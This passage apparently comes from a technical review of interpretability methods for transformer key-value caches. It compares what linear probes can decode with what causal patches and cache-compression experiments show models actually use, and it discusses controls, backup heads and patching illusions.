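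Some of the probes' success did not depend on the model having learned the task. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on models with their initial random weights, and in some cases the probes decoded the intermediate quantities nearly as well as they did in trained models. Even random layers can mix the three inputs in ways that let a linear probe decode a function of them.

To see what the answer positions read from $D$, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values at $D$ with those from another prompt, but only for queries at the answer positions. They left the residual stream at $D$ unchanged. Each source prompt differed from the target in just one of the three inputs.

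| What differs in the source prompt | Target's answer | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the source has $N=100$ instead of 255. Its quotient is then 6.25, which would give the answer 6 instead of 15. If the answer positions took the quotient from $D$, this patch should change the answer, but patches of this kind never did. Changing the source's $D$ changed nearly every answer. The model therefore uses these entries to determine which digit the prompt asks for, but apparently not to obtain the quotient.

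Ablations fit this account, though they would be weaker evidence on their own. Masking attention from the answer positions to $D$ in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Extending the mask back to layer 1 lowered it to 35.06%, so most of the useful information leaves $D$ very early. But the probes could already read the quotient fairly well in early layers, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that the quotient is part of that information.

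Darade and Thorat searched for the attention links that the models needed and found mostly separate routes from $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the answer. Models restricted to about a fifth of the possible links still averaged 93.40% accuracy. The division may happen at the answer positions after these routes meet. Darade and Thorat don't analyse the calculation there, so they don't claim that the model never calculates a quotient.

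The probes were trained on the residual stream, not the keys and values. However, these models have twelve heads and a residual stream of 384 coordinates. If every head has its own keys and values, as in the original transformer, the combined key matrix and the combined value matrix are both square and probably invertible. The quotient should then be readable from the cache at $D$ as well. The patch results would then mean that the cache holds the quotient but the answer positions don't use it, at least not enough to change an answer. The experiment counted complete answers, so it could have missed a small effect on the logits.

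### Decodable pixels that don't predict the answer

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, measured both properties across many parts of the same cache. They used two models that answer questions about text in photographs. In Gemma-4-12B, the image goes directly into the language model, while InternVL3.5-8B first processes it with a separate vision network. For both models, they divided each image into 16 large patches, each containing several tokens.

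They first trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from its keys and values in the first layer of the language model. A patch had a high score if the decoder reproduced its edges better with the correct cache entries than with the entries shuffled among positions. Then they measured how much the model needed each patch $u$ for its answer:

$$\Delta(u) = \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{full cache}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{cache without }u).$$

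To remove $u$, they masked its positions. They also recorded how much attention the question paid to each patch.

A patch near the centre or with a lot of texture might score high on both measures without any deeper connection. So within each image, Zhou and colleagues ranked the patches by each measure and removed the part of each ranking that attention, texture and position could predict. The correlation of what remains is a *partial correlation*. On 72 images that they hadn't used for training the decoder or choosing the direction of the test, the results were:

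| Compared with the effect of removing a patch | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How well the decoder reconstructs it | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| How much attention it gets | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.18) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. For attention, Zhou and colleagues adjusted only for texture and position. The correlation with attention is weak and explains only about 1% of the variation in the rankings, but it shows that the method can detect some relationship.

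### Was the study large enough?

With only 16 patches per image, a result near zero might mean that the study was too small. Zhou and colleagues decided in advance that a correlation of 0.15 was the smallest that would matter. When they added artificial effects of this size to their data, the analysis detected them in about 90% of simulations. The confidence intervals are more informative than this detection rate because they exclude correlations above about 0.06 for Gemma and 0.01 for InternVL.

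These limits apply to noisy measurements. The effects of removing the same patches in the two models correlated at only 0.12. If we treat this as the reliability of the measurement, noise would shrink any true correlation to about a third (the square root of 0.12, and a little less because the decoder's scores are noisy too). A true correlation of 0.15 would then appear as about 0.05, which the study could easily have missed. For Gemma, a true correlation of up to about 0.18 would be consistent with the data.

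This is probably too pessimistic, since the two models may really depend on different patches. But the study is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one.

Removing a single patch can also underestimate how much the model uses it when other patches contain the same information. Removing the whole image lowered the log-probability of the answer by an average of 8.1 in Gemma and 9.9 in InternVL, so the models clearly needed the image. Even so, removing a patch that contained the answer text usually had a larger effect than removing another patch. In images where Zhou and colleagues could locate that text, a random answer patch ranked above a random other patch with probability 0.79 in Gemma and 0.77 in InternVL.

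For the decoder's score, the corresponding probabilities were 0.41 and 0.37, so the patches that the decoder reconstructed best were more often away from the answer. This may be because the decoder reconstructs appearance, and a patch can look distinctive without containing text. A probe for the letters in each patch would more directly test whether the model uses the content that matters for the question.

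### Choosing what to delete

Software that compresses a cache must identify entries it can delete safely. If we can reconstruct a patch well from its entry, the entry might be valuable, or the patch might be redundant. Zhou and colleagues tested both ideas by deleting 4, 8 or 12 of the 16 patches. The table shows how much this lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, so smaller numbers are better.

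| Deleted first | Gemma: 4 | 8 | 12 | InternVL: 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least attention | 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.49 |
| Best reconstructed | 0.77 | 2.40 | 4.56 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 5.46 |
| Best reconstructed, adjusted | 1.16 | 3.20 | 5.49 | 1.54 | 2.95 | 5.35 |
| Random | 1.46 | 3.04 | 5.17 | 1.79 | 3.53 | 6.35 |

After adjustment for attention, texture and position, deleting patches by the decoder's score worked no better than deleting them at random in any of these tests. The unadjusted score beat random deletion when only four patches were deleted. An engineer could make some use of this, but the advantage seems to come from attention, texture and position, which are easier to measure. Deleting the patches with the least attention worked better in every case.

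Keeping the best-reconstructed patches didn't work either. Zhou and colleagues estimated that it was about as good as random deletion for Gemma and worse than random deletion for InternVL. They made these estimates by adding up the effects of removing single patches.

Deleting individual tokens instead of large patches changed the results slightly. Deleting the best-reconstructed half or three quarters of the tokens was safer than deleting tokens at random, by 0.97 to 1.31 in log-probability. So a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the model can do without a token. Attention was still a better guide to which tokens could be deleted at every level of compression.

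The decoder took keys and values as one input, and masking a patch removed both. The study therefore can't show whether the decodable pixel information was in the keys or the values, or which of the two the model relied on.

### Stored, reachable and used

For text caches, *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) makes a related distinction between whether the cache still contains a fact (*retention*), whether attention can still reach it (*accessibility*), and whether the model uses it in its answer (*utilization*). The paper studies these properties in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 90% of the cache deleted.

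Different heads can keep different tokens. A fact becomes hard to reach when every head has deleted the tokens that state it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues model this with $k$ separate routes to a token, each of which survives independently with probability at least $p$. The chance that at least one survives is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With eight routes, the chance that at least one survives is 99.6% when half of the entries are kept and 57% when a tenth are. The calculation shows why a model can lose much of its cache with little effect and then fail quickly as more is removed. Real heads don't delete tokens independently, so the actual numbers will differ. In the experiments, the rate of made-up answers rose sharply at about 90% compression, as did the share of answer tokens that no head had kept.

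Even when no head keeps the original tokens, later tokens may have copied the fact before the deletion. The experiments with outdated records and stored decisions show that this can happen. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues assume that it doesn't when they argue that the model can't answer correctly from the text after deletion.

They also trained linear probes to predict the answer's type, such as a person, a place or an organisation. Sometimes the probes still worked when the model had started to invent answers. In other cases their accuracy dropped while the model was still answering correctly. But an answer's type is much less information than the answer itself, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model still had the answer. The probes read hidden states after compression, not the keys or values, so their results don't show which of the two kept the information.

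### The experiment that would separate keys from values

We searched arXiv and found no study that trains separate probes on the keys and the values and also edits each separately. The search wasn't exhaustive, so such a study may exist. In the constructed examples, the probe works on one half of the cache while the other half controls the answer. Without such a study, we have no direct demonstration that this mismatch occurs in a trained language model.

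Ding and colleagues come close to testing this. They swapped keys and values separately and found that the values controlled the answer in their main model, while the keys had only a weak effect. They also tested probes on the values. The matching test would train the same probes on the keys. Huang and Liu separated the effects of editing keys and values within a single prompt, but their comparison does not cover what a probe can read from each.

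*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the heads that select the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a language model. It describes their keys as encoding each item's number in the list, and their values as encoding the identity of the letter token. These descriptions come from an analysis of small subspaces of the keys, queries and values. They suggest what keys and values contain in one type of head, but they don't show whether a linear probe could also have read the item number from the values or the letter from the keys.

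## How can one test whether the model uses what a probe reads in the cache?

The missing experiment can be done with existing tools. A researcher would train the same kind of probe on the keys, the values and the residual stream, then edit the cached keys and values separately and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Most of the work would go into the controls, because an edit, like a probe, can succeed for the wrong reason.

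### Prompts and probes

To test whether a model uses the box letter at the token "needle", a researcher can start with pairs of prompts in which every word keeps its position and only one variable differs. In one prompt, Box F has the needle and Box B has the comb. In the other, Box B has the needle and Box F has the comb. She also writes control pairs that agree on both boxes but differ elsewhere, such as in the contents of a third box. Swapping cache entries within a control pair should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the swap is disrupting the model in a way unrelated to the letter.

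Next she trains linear probes for the letter on the keys (with the rotation undone), on the values, and on the residual stream that produces both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the residual stream is six times as wide as a layer's keys, so a linear probe on the stream has six times as many weights. To equalise capacity, she can compress the stream to the width of the keys with a fixed random matrix, and also report the probe on the full stream because the compression may lose the letter. She also needs to score every probe on control labels and on the same model with random weights. Prompts that share a template or a pair of items should go in the same split, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising them.

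### Swaps and smaller edits

She then copies the keys, the values or both from one prompt of a pair into the other, first in single layers and then in groups of layers. Copying replaces everything in a vector, so she needs a narrower edit to connect the result to the probe. She moves the vector along $w$, the direction that separates F from B in the probe, until the probe's reading changes.

The usual control is a random edit of the same length as the probe edit. This is weak for keys, because most random directions barely change the attention scores. If the probe direction has a larger effect, that shows only that it overlaps with some queries. A stricter control lengthens the random edits until they change the scores as much as the probe edit does, measured for instance by the attention-weighted variance that Ruiz Williams uses. For values, the control can match the size of the change in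 the layer's output.

For one head, one query and one edited token, the output depends on the key only through its score, so two key edits that change the score equally have exactly the same effect. Comparing key edits is therefore informative only across several tokens, heads or queries, where edits along two directions can change attention by the same amount overall but shift it toward different tokens.

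In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a carefully matched control. They removed a set of directions that hidden states share across tasks, then compared the result with removing the same number of other directions, matched for *energy*, the average squared length of what the edit takes out. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the shared directions but stayed near the baseline when they removed the others. Energy measures length, so it can't replace the score measure for keys. They also found that directions estimated while the model processes the prompt often fail to reproduce the effect of directions estimated while it generates, so an experimenter should estimate the directions and make the edit at the same stage.

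### From the edited entry to new prompts

For each edit, she records the attention weights, the head's output, the direct effect on the logits and the total effect. She can also repeat the edit while holding later heads' attention weights at their original values. If the effect disappears, it depended on changes in where later heads attend.

Then she repeats the successful tests on new wordings, new items and new positions, without refitting anything. Position matters most in models that compress several tokens into one entry. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) lengthened a decorative comment in front of some code and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base switched between a right and a wrong completion. The pattern repeated every four tokens, which is how often the model starts a new compressed entry. In a lookup task with 128,000 tokens, accuracy differed by up to 40 points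 depending on where the fact fell in this cycle. They also replaced the output of individual layers and heads with its average, and found that some layers and heads mattered only for facts at certain points in the cycle. A null result at one position in such a model is therefore weak evidence about the next position.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the letter from the keys; the key swap and the probe edit both change the answer | The model uses the letter in the key, in roughly the form the probe reads | New wordings and positions |
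| The probe reads the letter from the values; only the key swap changes the answer | The readable copy in the values doesn't control this answer | Linear and non-linear probes on the keys |
| The probe succeeds on the half whose swap works, but the probe edit does nothing | The model uses that half through another direction or another property | Swap everything except the probe direction |
| The probe fails on the half whose swap works | The letter has a form the probe misses, or the half holds something else that leads to the answer | Probe the attention weights and the head's output |
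| Each half alone spoils the answer; both together give the source's answer | The halves depend on each other | Swap halves between prompts with the same letter |
| The head's output changes but the logits don't | Later layers ignore the change or make up for it | Hold later components fixed |
| Neither the head's output nor the logits change | These queries don't read the difference at this place | Other layers, and later tokens with copies |
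| Random edits with the same effect on scores or output move the answer just as far | The effect isn't specific to the probe's direction | A narrower hypothesis |
| Everything works, but only on the original prompts | The result may depend on wording or position | Vary one of them at a time |

### Vectors the model never produces

An edit can produce a vector outside the range the model normally computes. Suppose the vectors for one letter all lie within a distance of 1 from their average, and two of them are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) relative to it. Copying the first coordinate of the first vector into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the average. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in this simple setting, making enough of these patches will produce a vector outside the natural region.

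The software library *reward-lens* (2026) looks for such cases with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

which measures how far a vector $h$ is from the average $\mu$, relative to the natural spread $\Sigma$ in each direction. By default it flags vectors above 2 "in σ units". It calls a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output. The threshold needs calibration. If a key has 64 coordinates with a Gaussian distribution, an ordinary key has a raw distance of about 8, so a raw threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. It is safer to compare $D$ with its values on held-out natural vectors.

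Distance alone also can't separate harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore scores detection methods on interventions where the truth is known. It notes that an earlier training method shrinks departures overall without targeting the harmful ones. Swapping in whole vectors from real runs avoids part of the problem, because each vector is natural by itself. This doesn't guarantee that the swap is harmless, since nearest-key substitution ruined answers even though the substituted keys were real.

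### Halves that no longer fit together

Normally a token's key and value come from the same residual vector. In layers where the combined key matrix is invertible, the keys determine the values exactly. Swapping only the keys then generally creates a pair that the model could never produce, although both vectors come from real runs. Checking each vector separately would miss this, so the experimenter should calculate the distance for the key and value together.

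A key swap is meant to create some mismatch, since it should make a head read the target's content in the source's place. The mismatch becomes a fault when the entry depends on other context. In the constructed head with the hidden sign, for example, a key from a prompt with the same $z$ could reverse the answer. Swaps between prompts that agree on the variable of interest would reveal this fault.

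Work on reusing caches shows two causes of mismatch. In *KVShareArena* (2026), one Qwen3-8B agent wrote a note about some documents and a second agent answered questions from the note's cache. The second agent scored below the benchmark's floor on all three sets of questions when it used the cache directly, but correcting the positions brought the score close to the ceiling. When several agents had filled separate caches, correcting the positions still left up to 76% of the gap (with a wide interval of 46% to 119%), probably because the blocks had not attended to one another.

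Changed context has a similar effect within a single prompt. *PatchKV* (2026) reports that after an edit to earlier text, the values of the text that follows change most near the edit and generally less further on. The keys also change position. In the experiments with outdated records, Zhou and colleagues found that only moving the later entries had little effect, unlike recomputing them. So a researcher who swaps one sentence has to decide whether to test the entry by itself, leaving what follows unchanged, or to recompute what follows and test everything the entry influenced.

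### Backup components

A model can lose a component it normally uses and still answer correctly because another component takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after one whole attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing the change in a head's direct effect with the change in the logit. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired 1.5. Across a million tokens, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the ablation of many individual heads in its later layers.

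Holding later components at their original outputs prevents the repair and shows what the head contributed. It also blocks the ordinary routes by which the head influences later layers, so she should report the result with and without those components held fixed. As a further test, she can remove suspected backups together with the head.

### A patch that opens a dormant path

A patch along one direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is $-1$ in the target run and $+1$ in the source run, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 in both runs, although a later component would respond if it changed. The experimenter patches along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, replacing the target's component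 along $v$ with the source's:

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\,v = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, which can change the answer even though the prompts agree on that coordinate and differ on the one that nothing reads.

| Patch | Vector afterwards | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | No |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | No |
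| Whole vector | (1, 0) | No |

Makelov and colleagues recommend the check in the lower rows of this table. They used gradient descent to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of a name. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They then patched the disconnected part of the direction, the connected part and the whole vector separately. Using more directions doesn't avoid the problem, which was slightly stronger with 100. They also found a direction elsewhere that passed their tests, so patching a subspace can work.

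In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same algebra. In the example, we could also say that the diagonal and the direction at right angles to it both carry the variable and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent but find it implausible for the model, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. Under either view, the separate patches are worth running on the cache.

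Keys look especially exposed to this problem. For a single query, only one direction in the key affects the score and the rest are disconnected, so an optimised edit can easily combine a direction that separates the prompts with the one that changes the score. For values, $W_O$ usually discards nothing from a single head, because it maps to a wider vector. A direction in the value is then disconnected only if later layers ignore it.

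### Sums hidden behind dots

DeepSeek V3 correctly answers questions such as "How old was Mozart when he died, plus 93?" 54% of the time, and about 72% of the time if a hundred or more meaningless tokens, such as dots, stand between the question and the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked whether the model uses these positions to calculate. Using the logit lens, they found the retrieved fact (35 in the Mozart example) among the two strongest number tokens in 84.8% of correctly answered examples.

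They then took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the cache at the dots from one question (the donor) to the other (the target). The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the cases where the donor run had been correct and the target run wrong.

Decoding and intervention therefore agree only in part, but 84.8% and 13% measure different things. The original question stayed visible, so the model could still retrieve the target's fact, and a complete swap requires the copied information to override it. In a task with equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, usually to one that was neither the donor's nor the target's.

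Questions that add two facts provide stronger evidence. Brauer and colleagues changed the first fact and copied only the 12 positions where they could decode it in at least 15% of examples. The donor's answer rose by 65 places, 93% of the 70-place rise from copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions raised it by 12 places and never produced a full swap. The readout therefore found the positions that matter, but the model may not use the direction the logit lens reads, since the transplant moved everything stored at those positions. Replacing only the component for "35" with the one for another number would test whether it does.

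The transplants moved keys and values together. Separating them would be awkward in this model, because DeepSeek V3 compresses both into one vector.

### Persuasion through the keys

A language model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then switch to a wrong option after reading a persuasive passage. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced this switch to a few attention heads in the middle layers of four models. The heads copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3 8B, restoring one head's whole output from the run without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by 47.3 points on average. Restoring only its attention weights raised it by 42.1 points.

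To find out what in the keys controls this, Sun and colleagues fitted a direction that reproduces the head's attention scores. They removed this direction from all the keys, then added it back at one option with a strength of eight standard deviations. They did this for each of the four options in turn, so an edit with no effect gives 25%. They also trained linear probes to distinguish the correct option's tokens from the persuasion target's. In a separate experiment, they trained a small correction to the heads' keys. The table shows results on held-out questions.

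| Model | Probe accuracy | Chosen option after key edit | After value edit | After random key edit | Accuracy gained under persuasion with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 83% | 55.7% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 21.4 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 81% | 75.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.3 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 90% | 87.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 41.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 89.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 22.8 points |

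This looks very close to the missing experiment, but the key edit doesn't test what the probes read, because the edited direction comes from the attention scores and not from the probes. We also can't conclude from the probes' success that the key contains the distinction, or that the value doesn't, because the probes read the vector that both the key and value matrices take as input.

The labels are also a problem, because Sun and colleagues probed only prompts on which persuasion had succeeded, so the "persuasion target" was always the option the model chose. A probe could separate the two options by reading the model's own routing signal, even if that signal contained no information about which answer is true.

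The controls are also weaker than they look. Editing the keys along a random direction hardly changes the attention scores, so the failure of that edit shows only that the scores matter, which the definition of attention already implies. The value edit did not change the attention weights, and it may not have followed the direction in which the values carry the option. Sun and colleagues show elsewhere that the values do carry the option's identity to the output. An edit of eight standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so patching in natural attention weights gives better evidence of what happens during persuasion.

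The trained correction instead computes two features from the input to the key matrix and uses them to adjust the key. Reversing its sign lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points, and corrections to random heads had almost no effect. When Sun and colleagues trained it on two kinds of appeal, such as emotional and logical ones, it also improved accuracy on a third kind, by 8.5 to 45.2 points. The input therefore contains information that could make the model harder to persuade. Like a trained reader, the correction shows what the heads can do with that information after training. The size of the gains suggests that the heads did not already use it this way.

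### Three tests passed and one failed

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies four tests to the outputs of attention heads, but the same logic holds for keys and values. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B answers questions that add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Probes could read task information from the heads. After ablating the leading head, Quirke restored its original output at the prompt's tokens, which repaired 82% of the damage.

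He then moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the output came from another subtraction prompt instead. The patch had therefore moved something much broader than the operation, even though the first result alone looks like a transfer of "addition".

Restoring a head's own output brings back everything it contained, so the repair doesn't show which part the model used. This head is also in the first layer, where attention can only mix information about individual tokens, so a finished "add" command there would be surprising.

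Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed it cleanly. In a Llama-3 head for questions about digits, restoring the head's output repaired all of the damage, but moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001. The model still depends on these heads, but the failed test is evidence against the idea that they contain an operation that works in any prompt.

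It is less certain whether the test could have detected such an operation. As a positive control, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen on prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the same vector never succeeded. The target prompts in the main test also specified their operation, so the instruction in the text might have overridden even a real "addition" state. A small model trained on addition and subtraction gave a clearer positive result, but in only one of three training runs.

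### Why a null edit doesn't show that information is unused

Makelov and colleagues mention that overwriting a feature the model uses may leave its predictions unchanged because the feature also exists elsewhere or a backup takes over. In the cache, this can also happen because the tokens that gain and lose attention have equivalent values, the softmax is saturated, or later tokens copied the information before the edit. The edit may also follow the probe's direction while the model reads the same fact along another direction.

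The measurement can also hide an effect. Counting only complete swaps in the equation task would have given 6.4% and missed the rise of more than 200 ranks. Small samples add uncertainty. In a further test on Qwen, Quirke tried to change an operation inside a longer calculation and got the source's answer in 0 of 32 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 10.9%.

A defensible negative claim therefore specifies the edit, where it was made, the prompts used and the largest effect that the data allow. The claim is more convincing if the same procedure detects a known effect of similar size, and if removing the other copies and the likely backups at the same time also changes nothing. Even then, the model may use the information to answer questions that the experimenter didn't test.
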